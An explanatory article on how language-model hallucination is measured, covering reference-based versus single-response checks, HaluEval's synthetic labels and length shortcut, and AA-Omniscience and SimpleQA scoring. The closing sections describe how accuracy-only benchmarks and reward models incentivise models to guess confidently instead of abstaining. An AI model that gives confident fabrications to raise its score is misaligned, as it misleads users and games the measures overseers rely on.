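# Checking language models for hallucination: evaluation against reference knowledge and evaluation of single responses

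## Checking an answer against knowledge and judging it alone

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The text stays fluent even when the content is wrong. A *hallucination* is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the source it was told to follow. Researchers test for hallucinations in two broad ways. *Knowledge-grounded evaluation* compares the response with outside knowledge, such as a stored answer, a document or search results. *Single-response evaluation* gives a judge only the question and the response.

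The term "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a perception without an external stimulus. Machine translation researchers borrowed it for translations unrelated to the source text, and summarisation researchers used it for statements the source document did not support. With chatbots, people began using it for nearly every kind of false statement. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of fourteen bibliographic databases by Maleki and colleagues, which found no consistent definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A reported drop in hallucination therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted.

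### True, supported, or both

*Factuality* is agreement with facts about the world, and *faithfulness* is agreement with a supplied document, whether or not the document is true. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a news item about Taylor Swift that gives the title of the album *1989 (Taylor's Version)* as "1988". A summary that copies "1988" is faithful but false, and changing it to "1989" would make it true but unsupported by the document.

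The same gap can appear when the article contains no misprint. In another of their cases, an article describes an injured chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park, and the summary says the animal was found in Cardiff. Marl Park is in Cardiff, but the article does not mention the city. The addition does a newspaper reader no harm, but someone who asked for a summary of the article alone has received extra information and cannot tell from the summary which part it is.

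*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factuality as a separate problem. In its example, a user asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers Tokyo, 2021. By late 2024 this answer misinforms the user, because Paris had since held the Games. The broader definition counts it as a hallucination, but *HalluLens* does not, because the answer matches what the model learned. The paper separates the two problems because their remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline questions reduces invented content without adding knowledge, while giving it documents to read adds knowledge. Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced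 models trained on it.

A model can also decline to answer or say that it does not know. This *abstention* is not hallucination, because the response presents nothing as fact. Hedged wrong answers are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues treat them as expressed uncertainty, because a hedge warns the reader to check. The annotation guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, similarly call a wrong answer with visible hesitation an error, and a fabricated claim stated as fact a hallucination. Of the 24 first authors whom Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

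One paragraph of a long response may contain a dozen factual statements, ten of them correct, so many evaluators split responses into *atomic claims*, short statements carrying one fact each, and check them separately. The *hallucination rate* is the share of responses, or of claims, that a test counts as hallucinated, and it can differ greatly depending on which of the two is counted. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reported a rate of 19.5% for ChatGPT, or 977 of 5,000 whole responses, to queries selected because the model's answers to them varied most. This rate doesn't measure how many individual claims were false.

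### One answer, five procedures

A *reference is* the outside knowledge against which a judge checks an answer. The judge may be a person or a *model judge*, a language model that grades the responses of other models. Either can work with a reference or without one, and this determines the kind of evaluation. A *self-consistency check* is a borderline case of single-response evaluation, in which the tester asks the same model the same question several times and checks whether the content of its answers stays the same.

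In an invented example, a user asks, "When did the Forth Bridge open?" and the model replies, "The Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1890. Thomas Bouch designed it." The year is right, but the designers were John Fowler and Benjamin Baker. The mistake is plausible because Bouch had planned an earlier bridge for the site, which its backers dropped after his Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879.

| Procedure | What the judge has besides the question and the response | "Opened in 1890" (true) | "Thomas Bouch designed it" (false) |
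| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored answer | The answer "1890" | Passes | Not checked |
| Supplied document | A leaflet that credits Bouch and gives no date | Flagged | Passes |
| Web search | Pages that turn up for each claim | Passes | Flagged, if the search goes well |
| Model judge alone | Nothing | Depends on the judge's memory | Depends on the judge's memory |
| Repeated sampling | Five more responses from the same model | Passes if the year is stable | Flagged if the name varies |

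The benchmark's stored answer covers only what the question asked. If a response answers the question correctly but also names the wrong designer, the benchmark has no entry to check that name against, so the response counts as correct.

For the document check, suppose the user had supplied a tourist leaflet and told the model to answer only from it. The leaflet wrongly credits Bouch and omits the opening date. The check would then pass the answer's false claim about Bouch and fail its correct opening date. Both verdicts would be right, because this check measures faithfulness to the leaflet. If the leaflet had been accurate and included the date, the verdicts would also have matched the facts.

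Search comes closest to what most people want from a fact-checker. It finds that one of the two claims is false, so the hallucination rate is 50% by claims and 100% by responses. Qi and colleagues point out that search can still fail through poor queries, poor results or misreading of the results. Here, a search for Bouch and the Forth would bring up pages about his abandoned plan, which a hasty reader could mistake for confirmation.

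A model judge working alone can use only the knowledge stored in its weights during training, often called its parametric knowledge. It can catch the error if that knowledge includes Fowler and Baker, but it misses the error if it has the same confusion as the model that wrote the answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, call such failures silent because nothing in the judge's output shows that the verdict is unreliable.

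Suppose repeated sampling produces five new responses. All five give 1890, but two name Bouch as the designer, one names Baker, one names Fowler, and one names William Arrol, who was the contractor. The check flags the designer's name because the responses disagree, so nobody needs to know who designed the bridge. If all five had named Bouch, the check would have flagged nothing.

Real evaluators disagree in much the same way. Qi and colleagues ran four automatic evaluators on four news summaries, and no summary got the same verdict from all four. FacTool, which searches the web, rejected the only summary that was both faithful and true. A model judge with HaluEval's prompt passed all four, including one that placed a robbery in Ballymena, a detail that was neither in the article nor correct. The choice of procedure affected what counted as a hallucination, but four summaries are too few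 to estimate error rates. Three of the evaluators also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, by now a very old model, and FacTool was not designed for summaries.

### Cases near the border

Human annotation is knowledge-grounded when annotators may use a search engine, because the search results serve as a reference. It is easy to mistake for single-response evaluation when the dataset shows only a query, a response and a yes-or-no label. Li and colleagues' labellers used a search engine, so their labels are knowledge-grounded.

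Search-based checkers such as SAFE use a language model to look up the individual facts in a long response. They are also knowledge-grounded, because their verdicts depend on outside evidence, even though they gather it only after the response exists. Unlike a stored answer, which can be vetted before the test begins, the pages they find during the test are unvetted.

The system that Badshah and colleagues propose uses both methods, choosing between them case by case. The model judge first decides from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and decides again, and if it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The thresholds are set using questions with known answers and are meant to keep the share of wrong verdicts below a chosen level. With that level at 20% and Qwen3-14B as judge, the system settled about 45% of cases on TriviaQA without searching. Its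 final score combines verdicts made with and without a search.

Repeated sampling compares several responses from the same model, so "single-response" describes it loosely, but it uses no outside knowledge. SelfCheckGPT is the usual example. The method misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, because without a reference answer they look the same as consistent correct answers. Kim and colleagues call a confident error a *confabulation* if no rewording of the question, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the right answer, and a *semantic illusion* if one of them does. Their procedure also asks the same model many times, but it is knowledge-grounded because they need the correct answer to tell whether any attempt was right.

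The label "reference-free" can be misleading. Much of the literature concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and the model answers from them, and there the label usually means only that the evaluator has no stored answer. *Ragas* (2023) uses the term for a method that scores, among other things, whether the answer is grounded in the retrieved text. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, applies it to five detectors that all take in the retrieved text along with the query and the response. One of them, Lynx, is instructed to fail any answer that adds information beyond the document. In all these cases, the retrieved text is the reference. Badshah and colleagues apply the label even to *SAGE* (2025), whose judge gathers evidence from the web.

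### The reference world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that calling something a hallucination always assumes some reference, stated or not. In their opening example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher working on general question answering might not, because it is true.

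Their way out is to make three choices explicit. The *reference world* fixes what counts as true for the task, and it can be a document, a database or the position on a chessboard. The *view* is the part of that world the model can see. The *conflict policy* settles which source wins when two disagree. Given a reference world *W* and a policy *P*, a truth function *T* assigns each atomic claim *c*, made in response to an input *x*, one of three values:

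*T*(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

A response hallucinates if and only if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. Suppose a model with no documents states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model's view is empty, but the reference world contains the official record, which lists Jon Fosse as the winner, so the response hallucinates. An agent also hallucinates if it reports a "Submit" button on a web page that offers only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". In this case, the reference world is the page's code.

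The value "unknown" makes this definition stricter than common usage in one respect. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count a claim as hallucinated when the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it. Many document-based tests do count such a claim if the model was told to stay within the source. Whether the Cardiff summary counts as hallucinated depends on whether the tester treats the article as the whole truth or as part of it.

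The definition is easiest to apply when the tester builds the world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) did this with small grid-based games, chess positions and records of command-line work, and scored answers by rule, without a judge. The command-line questions fit this approach slightly less well, because a language model wrote them from records of changes to the files. On those questions GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, hallucinated 5.9% of the time overall, but 23.1% of the time when the question tested whether it would recognise insufficient evidence.

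Liu and colleagues concede that no such complete record exists for open questions about the real world. They suggest a bounded and dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the test then measures agreement with the snapshot. This seems the right trade-off, though errors in the snapshot will lead to wrong verdicts.

A model judging an answer without a reference relies on its own knowledge instead. According to *SAGE*, detailed instructions do not help such a judge past the limits of its parametric knowledge. Like an external reference, that knowledge is a snapshot, but nobody can read through it or correct it entry by entry. Qi and colleagues warn of circular checking, in which a model may "lie to verify a lie".

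A score that checks answers against a reference can be high simply because no reference was supplied. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) inadvertently showed this with a faithfulness score based on whether claims contradict the supplied text. Answers written with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while those written without passages scored 0.978 because there was no text for them to contradict.

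Model judges don't always use the reference they are given, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and asked model judges to grade candidate answers against it. Reliability dropped sharply across a broad set of judges, which relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. Common changes to the prompt did not fix the problem. An evaluation designed to check answers against reference knowledge can therefore still reflect the judge's own knowledge on questions where the two disagree.

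## HaluEval: the same judge with and without reference knowledge

HaluEval, a benchmark from 2023, allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of evaluation because Li and colleagues ran the same judge with and without outside knowledge. They built 30,000 of its 35,000 samples from existing datasets that come with reference material. The other 5,000 are ChatGPT's responses to general requests, which people labelled one by one. The judge was also ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its scores are out of date. The dataset is still in use. *CHORD* (October 2026), a paper on hallucination detection, draws on its questions.

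### False answers written to order

Li and colleagues took 10,000 items each from HotpotQA (questions with answers in Wikipedia), OpenDialKG (conversations with supporting facts) and CNN/Daily Mail (news articles with summaries). For each item, they gave ChatGPT the reference material and the right answer, and asked it for a false answer that sounded plausible. The prompt for questions listed four kinds of error: contradicting the reference material, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a faulty inference. In one worked example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is Highway 60 and the false one is Highway 70.

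ChatGPT wrote two false candidates per item, one from the whole instruction given at once and one from the instruction given in parts over a conversation. It then kept the more plausible one. One item asks which party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The stored right answer is "Conservative", and the false one is "Labour Party".

This process was fully automatic. An answer is labeled "hallucinated" because ChatGPT was instructed to write a false one, whether or not it did. The filtering step may have added mistakes. Its prompt asked for the "best and correct answer" of the pair, so if one candidate happened to be true, the prompt favored picking it, and the dataset would then list a true answer as a hallucination. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, point out more generally that labels of this kind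 can be wrong in both directions, since the supposedly clean samples may also contain errors.

HaluEval's prompts give some grounds for the worry. By the paper's numbering, 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers to questions belong to the "too general or too specific" group, but an answer can be too general and still be true, as "a federal highway" would be for the Zilpo Road question. The prompt for summaries uses the article about the chameleon in Marl Park, and its example of a hallucination is the summary that mentions Cardiff. But its example of a *right* summary places the animal in Cardiff Bay, which isn't in the article either.

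*HalluSAE* (2026) provides a partial check on HaluEval's labels. GPT-4o annotated 1,876 HaluEval samples for an experiment, human experts reviewed the results, and 76 samples (about 4%) were dropped as ambiguous. In a quarter of those 76, the answers differed in how specific they were, such as "China" and "Beijing". The aim was to clean a new dataset, so 4% is not an error rate for HaluEval's labels.

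### Labels for real responses

The general set began with 52,000 requests from the training data of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. ChatGPT answered each request three times, and Li and colleagues kept the 5,000 requests whose three answers were least similar in meaning. They then picked thirty labellers, all with at least an undergraduate education, whose verdicts on trial examples came closest to the researchers' own. Three labellers judged each response with the help of a search engine, and the majority verdict became the label. They counted unverifiable, false or irrelevant content as hallucination, which is broader than most definitions. For example, they marked a response as hallucinated when ChatGPT was asked to retrieve the oldest photo of a cat and offered a daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", supposedly by Antoine Claudet in 1840.

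Agreement among the labellers was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of labeller pairs that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. With 19.5% of the responses labelled as hallucinated, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 69% of the time. A kappa of 0.811 therefore means that real pairs agreed about 94% of the time.

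An earlier version of the paper reported 616 hallucinated responses instead of 977, but the same kappa. At least 361 labels must have changed between the versions, so the kappa may have been calculated from the older labels.

### The paired test

The basic test on questions was a single-response evaluation. ChatGPT saw a question and one answer, either the right one or the false one, and had to say whether the answer contained hallucinated information. Li and colleagues then repeated the test as a knowledge-grounded evaluation by adding retrieved facts to the prompt. In a separate variation, they asked ChatGPT to write out its reasoning but gave it no extra facts.

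| Material | What ChatGPT judged | Basic accuracy | With retrieved facts | With written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Question and answer | 62.59% | 76.83% | 59.58% |
| Dialogue | Conversation and response | 72.40% | 73.80% | 71.39% |
| General requests | Request and response | 86.22% | 90.73% | 86.50% |
| Summaries | Article and summary | 58.53% | Not applicable | 61.21% |

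The retrieved facts helped ChatGPT most clearly on questions. Guessing would score about 50% there, and the facts raised ChatGPT's accuracy from about 13 points above that to about 27. Written reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy. ChatGPT seems to have lacked information that reasoning could not supply. The facts came from Wikipedia, which is also the source of HotpotQA's questions, so the reference suited the questions unusually well. Retrieval should help less when a judge searches the open web for evidence on arbitrary claims.

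HaluEval reports no separate result with retrieved facts for summaries because the judge always had the article, which is the reference for that task. ChatGPT still did little better than guessing, so having the reference in the prompt was evidently not enough for a model this weak.

The gain in dialogue was only 1.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the most common errors there, in which a false response swaps the true name for a similar one, are hard to detect with outside knowledge. Their own example seems to contradict this, because the supplied facts name Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight* and the false response names Steven Spielberg. Their error counts better fit the explanation that ChatGPT mostly erred by rejecting true responses, which the supplied facts might not prevent. An accuracy of 72.40% on 10,000 items means 2,760 errors, and the paper lists only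 891 false responses that ChatGPT failed to catch. In the Nolan example, the true response adds that he also made *Insomnia* and *Inception*, which the supplied facts do not mention, so a judge who relied on those facts might still reject it.

On questions, by contrast, most of the errors (3,109 of 3,741) were false answers that ChatGPT failed to detect. These totals deserve some caution, because the paper's breakdown by type of error lists 3,106 failures on summaries for a type that has only 2,614 samples in the benchmark.

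The figures for general requests are the highest but the least informative. So few of the responses are labelled "hallucinated" that a judge that always answered "no hallucination" would score about 80%. The paper gives two different baselines for ChatGPT on this set, 79.44% in the main results and 86.22% in the comparison with retrieved facts. The earlier version gives 86.22% in both places, so the higher figure is probably left over from the older labels. Those labels marked only 616 responses as hallucinated, so always answering "no hallucination" would have scored about 88%. On either set of labels, ChatGPT without references did slightly worse than a judge that always gave that answer.

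The score of 90.73% with retrieved facts is higher than both constant scores, which suggests that retrieval helps. The size of the benefit is uncertain because this run probably covered a different number of responses from the baseline. With 5,000 responses, scores can only change in steps of 0.02 percentage points, so a score of 90.73% would be impossible.

### A shortcut through the false answers

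The prompt told ChatGPT to make each false answer at most about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is a single word such as "Conservative". Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, measured the answers to HaluEval's questions and found that the false ones averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that rejects any answer of 25 characters or more would therefore reach about 92% accuracy using length alone, above ChatGPT's 76.83% with retrieved facts. Friel and Sanyal work for Galileo, which sells hallucination detection, and they wrongly describe the right answers as ChatGPT's own, but neither point affects the lengths. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

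A detector can learn this kind of giveaway. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to detect hallucinations and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed hallucinations and false alarms. It scored 0.996 on HaluEval's questions. The same method scored only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on the team's own TRIVIA+, two datasets of errors that models had made unprompted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted without special training, scored 0.825 on HaluEval, 0.617 on RAGTruth and 0.694 on TRIVIA+. Training gave a large advantage on HaluEval's synthetic errors but none on TRIVIA+. A near-perfect HaluEval score from a trained detector is therefore weak evidence that it would catch natural hallucinations.

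Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) go further in *PARALLAX* and report that a simple comparison of wording separates HaluEval's right and false answers almost perfectly. But they assume that both answers appear in the prompt, and the judge in HaluEval's standard test sees only one. When Li and colleagues showed ChatGPT a right answer for comparison, its accuracy on questions fell to 49.19%, so it was making little use of the difference in wording.

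This criticism applies less to the paired test than to the individual scores. The false answers were the same length whether or not ChatGPT had the retrieved facts, so length cannot explain the 14-point gain.

### What the scores and rates leave out

A HaluEval score measures how well a model recognizes hallucinations in text that ChatGPT wrote. It does not measure how often the model itself hallucinates, because the test does not check anything the model writes. Readers can easily mistake one for the other when the score appears among other safety results, as it does in *aiXamine* (2025), a testing platform that reports the percentage of samples a model classifies correctly. A model could do well on this test and still invent facts whenever a user asks about something obscure. *CHORD* avoids the problem by having models write new answers from HaluEval's passages. It uses the stored false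 answers only for grading and does not show them to the models.

The 19.5% rate from the general set describes ChatGPT's own responses, but only to requests on which its answers diverged. Li and colleagues chose these requests because they reasoned that a model tends to contradict itself when it makes things up. The rate is therefore probably higher than an ordinary user would have seen, though it is hard to say by how much. Answers can also diverge without hallucination, as when someone asks for a story, and stories were among the five most common topics in the set.

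The selection also causes the general set to under-represent errors that ChatGPT repeats in every answer, which a self-consistency check also misses. If ChatGPT had named Thomas Bouch as the designer of the Forth Bridge in all three of its answers, the answers would have looked alike and the request would probably have been dropped before any labeller saw it. A detector that relies on disagreement between answers would therefore do better on this set than in ordinary use.

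Even with a good reference, someone has to decide what counts as a correction. One example from Li and colleagues illustrates this, though they meant it to show the value of retrieved knowledge. A user asks for five important dates in US history, and ChatGPT's list begins with 4 July 1776, "Declaration of Independence signing". Li and colleagues call the date a factual error because, according to Wikipedia, the signing took place "primarily" on 2 August. Given the sentence from Wikipedia, ChatGPT changes the date to 2 August, and they present the result as the corrected response. But Congress adopted the Declaration on 4 July, the date Americans celebrate. For a list of important dates, it would have made more sense to keep 4 July and change "signing" to "adoption".

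## AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA: short questions with a stored answer

Unlike HaluEval, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure how often a model itself gives false answers. Both consist of short factual questions that the model answers *closed-book*, meaning from memory, without documents or a search tool. Each reply is checked against a single stored answer. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and still publishes new scores for it.

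### Writing and grading a question

A stored answer is only useful if the question has no other right answer. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions could not include "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would both be right. The question had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also could not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024).

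*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent built on GPT-5 to draft questions from authoritative sources, then revise or discard the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences.

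One of them asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A model judge compares each reply with the stored answer and gives it one of four grades:

| Grade | Example reply |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The model writes that it is not certain of the value |

SimpleQA uses the same grades except "partially correct".

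Hedged answers need their own grading rule. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, despite the hedge, which Kim and colleagues would call expressed uncertainty. Under AA-Omniscience's 2025 grading prompt, a reply that states the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment and then gives two possible names counts as not attempted.

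The same prompt is inconsistent about precision. It tells the grader to accept "100.2 million" when the stored answer is "100 million", but to mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the stored answer is 28. It also counts a software version given as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" as incorrect, even though its explanation calls that answer "correct but incomplete". A model loses a point for an incorrect answer but nothing for a partially correct one, so such cases could affect models with close scores. In an August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced the graders of three benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, and it reports that the update moved most models by less than a point on its overall index.

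### Three scores from the same answers

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. AA-Omniscience reports three figures:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong, which includes correct answers in the denominator.

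In this invented example, two models each face 100 questions, and no answer is partially correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right / wrong / abstained | 70 / 27 / 3 | 40 / 10 / 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Net score | 43 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 90% (27 of 30) | 17% (10 of 60) |
| Wrong answers among those attempted | 28% (27 of 97) | 20% (10 of 50) |

Model A leads on accuracy and net score, but B has a far lower hallucination rate. When A lacks the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one, whereas B usually declines. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If the penalty were two points, B would lead by 20 to 16. B overtakes A at a penalty of about 1.8 points.

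The last row uses the number of questions the model attempted as the denominator, as Bang and colleagues do in HalluLens. This denominator narrows the gap between A and B, and with real models it can reverse the order. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Sonnet got 5.7% of SimpleQA right and 19.3% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. By AA-Omniscience's formula, Claude 3 Sonnet's hallucination rate would be 20% and GPT-4o's 98%. But 77% of the answers Claude 3 Sonnet gave were wrong, compared with 61% of GPT-4o's.

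Artificial Analysis combines the figures in two ways that can rank models differently. It ranks models on the benchmark by net score. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These weights would give model A 7.5 index points and model B 8.2, so B would overtake A. A model that refused every question would get 5 points, as many as one that answered every question and got half right.

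### AA-Omniscience's results

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models on 6,000 questions, and only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives its hallucination rate as 48%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of them.

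Scores then rose quickly. In an April 2026 list by Mikhail Doroshenko, Claude Opus 4.7 has a score of 26.17, second among 367 entries. In October, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

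Even on the harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of responses that were wrong answers, about 12%. Another way to measure this is the hallucination rate, which divides that share by the 21% of responses that were not correct and gives roughly 57% (anywhere from about 51% to 63%, given rounding in the published figures). The best model on net score therefore still gives a wrong answer more often than not when it doesn't have the right one, though this situation arises much less often than it did for the 2025 models on their questions.

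Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both about 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon scores at most 64. Given its hallucination rate, Carbon's accuracy is therefore at most about 66%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives at least 12 fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, but at most four or five wrong answers, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2.

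LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that small can hardly store many of the answers, so it must be declining most of the questions. Readers need a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate to judge how useful it is.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues tested draft questions on models from several laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. A person asking about better-known facts should get fewer wrong answers.

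### SimpleQA and its label errors

OpenAI also made SimpleQA hard on purpose. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. The best model in the original paper, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly.

To estimate how many stored answers were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader rejected 56 of these answers. Fifteen rejections were the grader's mistakes, and 13 were for answers that the third person got wrong or left incomplete. The other 28 came from real problems in the dataset, which put its error rate at about 3%. One of these questions had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

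In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found more problems with the original set, which included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the stored answers against sources. During the checks, they dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and they corrected some of the others.

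The 12% figure does not apply to SimpleQA as a whole. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. Well-informed models are marked wrong when the stored answer is false, so this preference probably raised the share of faulty questions before the check began.

Other stored answers were right but too exact. SimpleQA's stored answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, so the grader rejected 2,111,532. Haas and colleagues gave numerical answers an acceptable range, usually within 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

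That score is SimpleQA's headline figure, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. With *n* questions, *m* of them attempted, it simplifies to:

*F* = 2*c* / (*n* + *m*)

One more guess adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a version of this loophole. A model with an F-score of 56% can raise its expected score with any guess that has more than a 28% chance of being right, whereas under AA-Omniscience's net score the chance must be above 50%.

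Gemini 2.5 Pro led the finished SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3. Both models are now well behind the frontier, and judging by AA-Omniscience, closed-book recall seems to have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, also published in September 2025, reports that some models already scored near 100% on SimpleQA. This presumably refers to models with search, since Haas and colleagues also found near-perfect performance once they allowed tools. With search, the test mostly measures whether a model can find the right page rather than what it remembers.

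### Whether accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination persists partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random, for example, will earn the point about one time in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

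The company's summary of the paper illustrates this with SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The net scores would be −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident the model must be before answering, with a penalty to match. For a confidence target *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *q* of being right can then expect to earn

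*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points by answering, and this is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives 9. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 corresponds to a 50% target, which its 2025 prompt did not state. The prompt only told models that admitting ignorance was better than getting the answer wrong. A model that declined whenever it was less than 70% sure would have followed this instruction and lost points for it.

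The Algorithmic Bridge responded in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree, and point to school and university entrance exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. Their more distinctive claim is that adding hallucination tests will achieve little while most of the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis did add AA-Omniscience to its main index when it removed MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test scored by accuracy alone, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. But accuracy on AA-Omniscience still counts for twice as much in the index as avoiding hallucination.

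Changing benchmarks may also not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's responses during training, and to model judges. If these give higher scores to confident and detailed answers, training will encourage detailed fabrications regardless of what public leaderboards reward.

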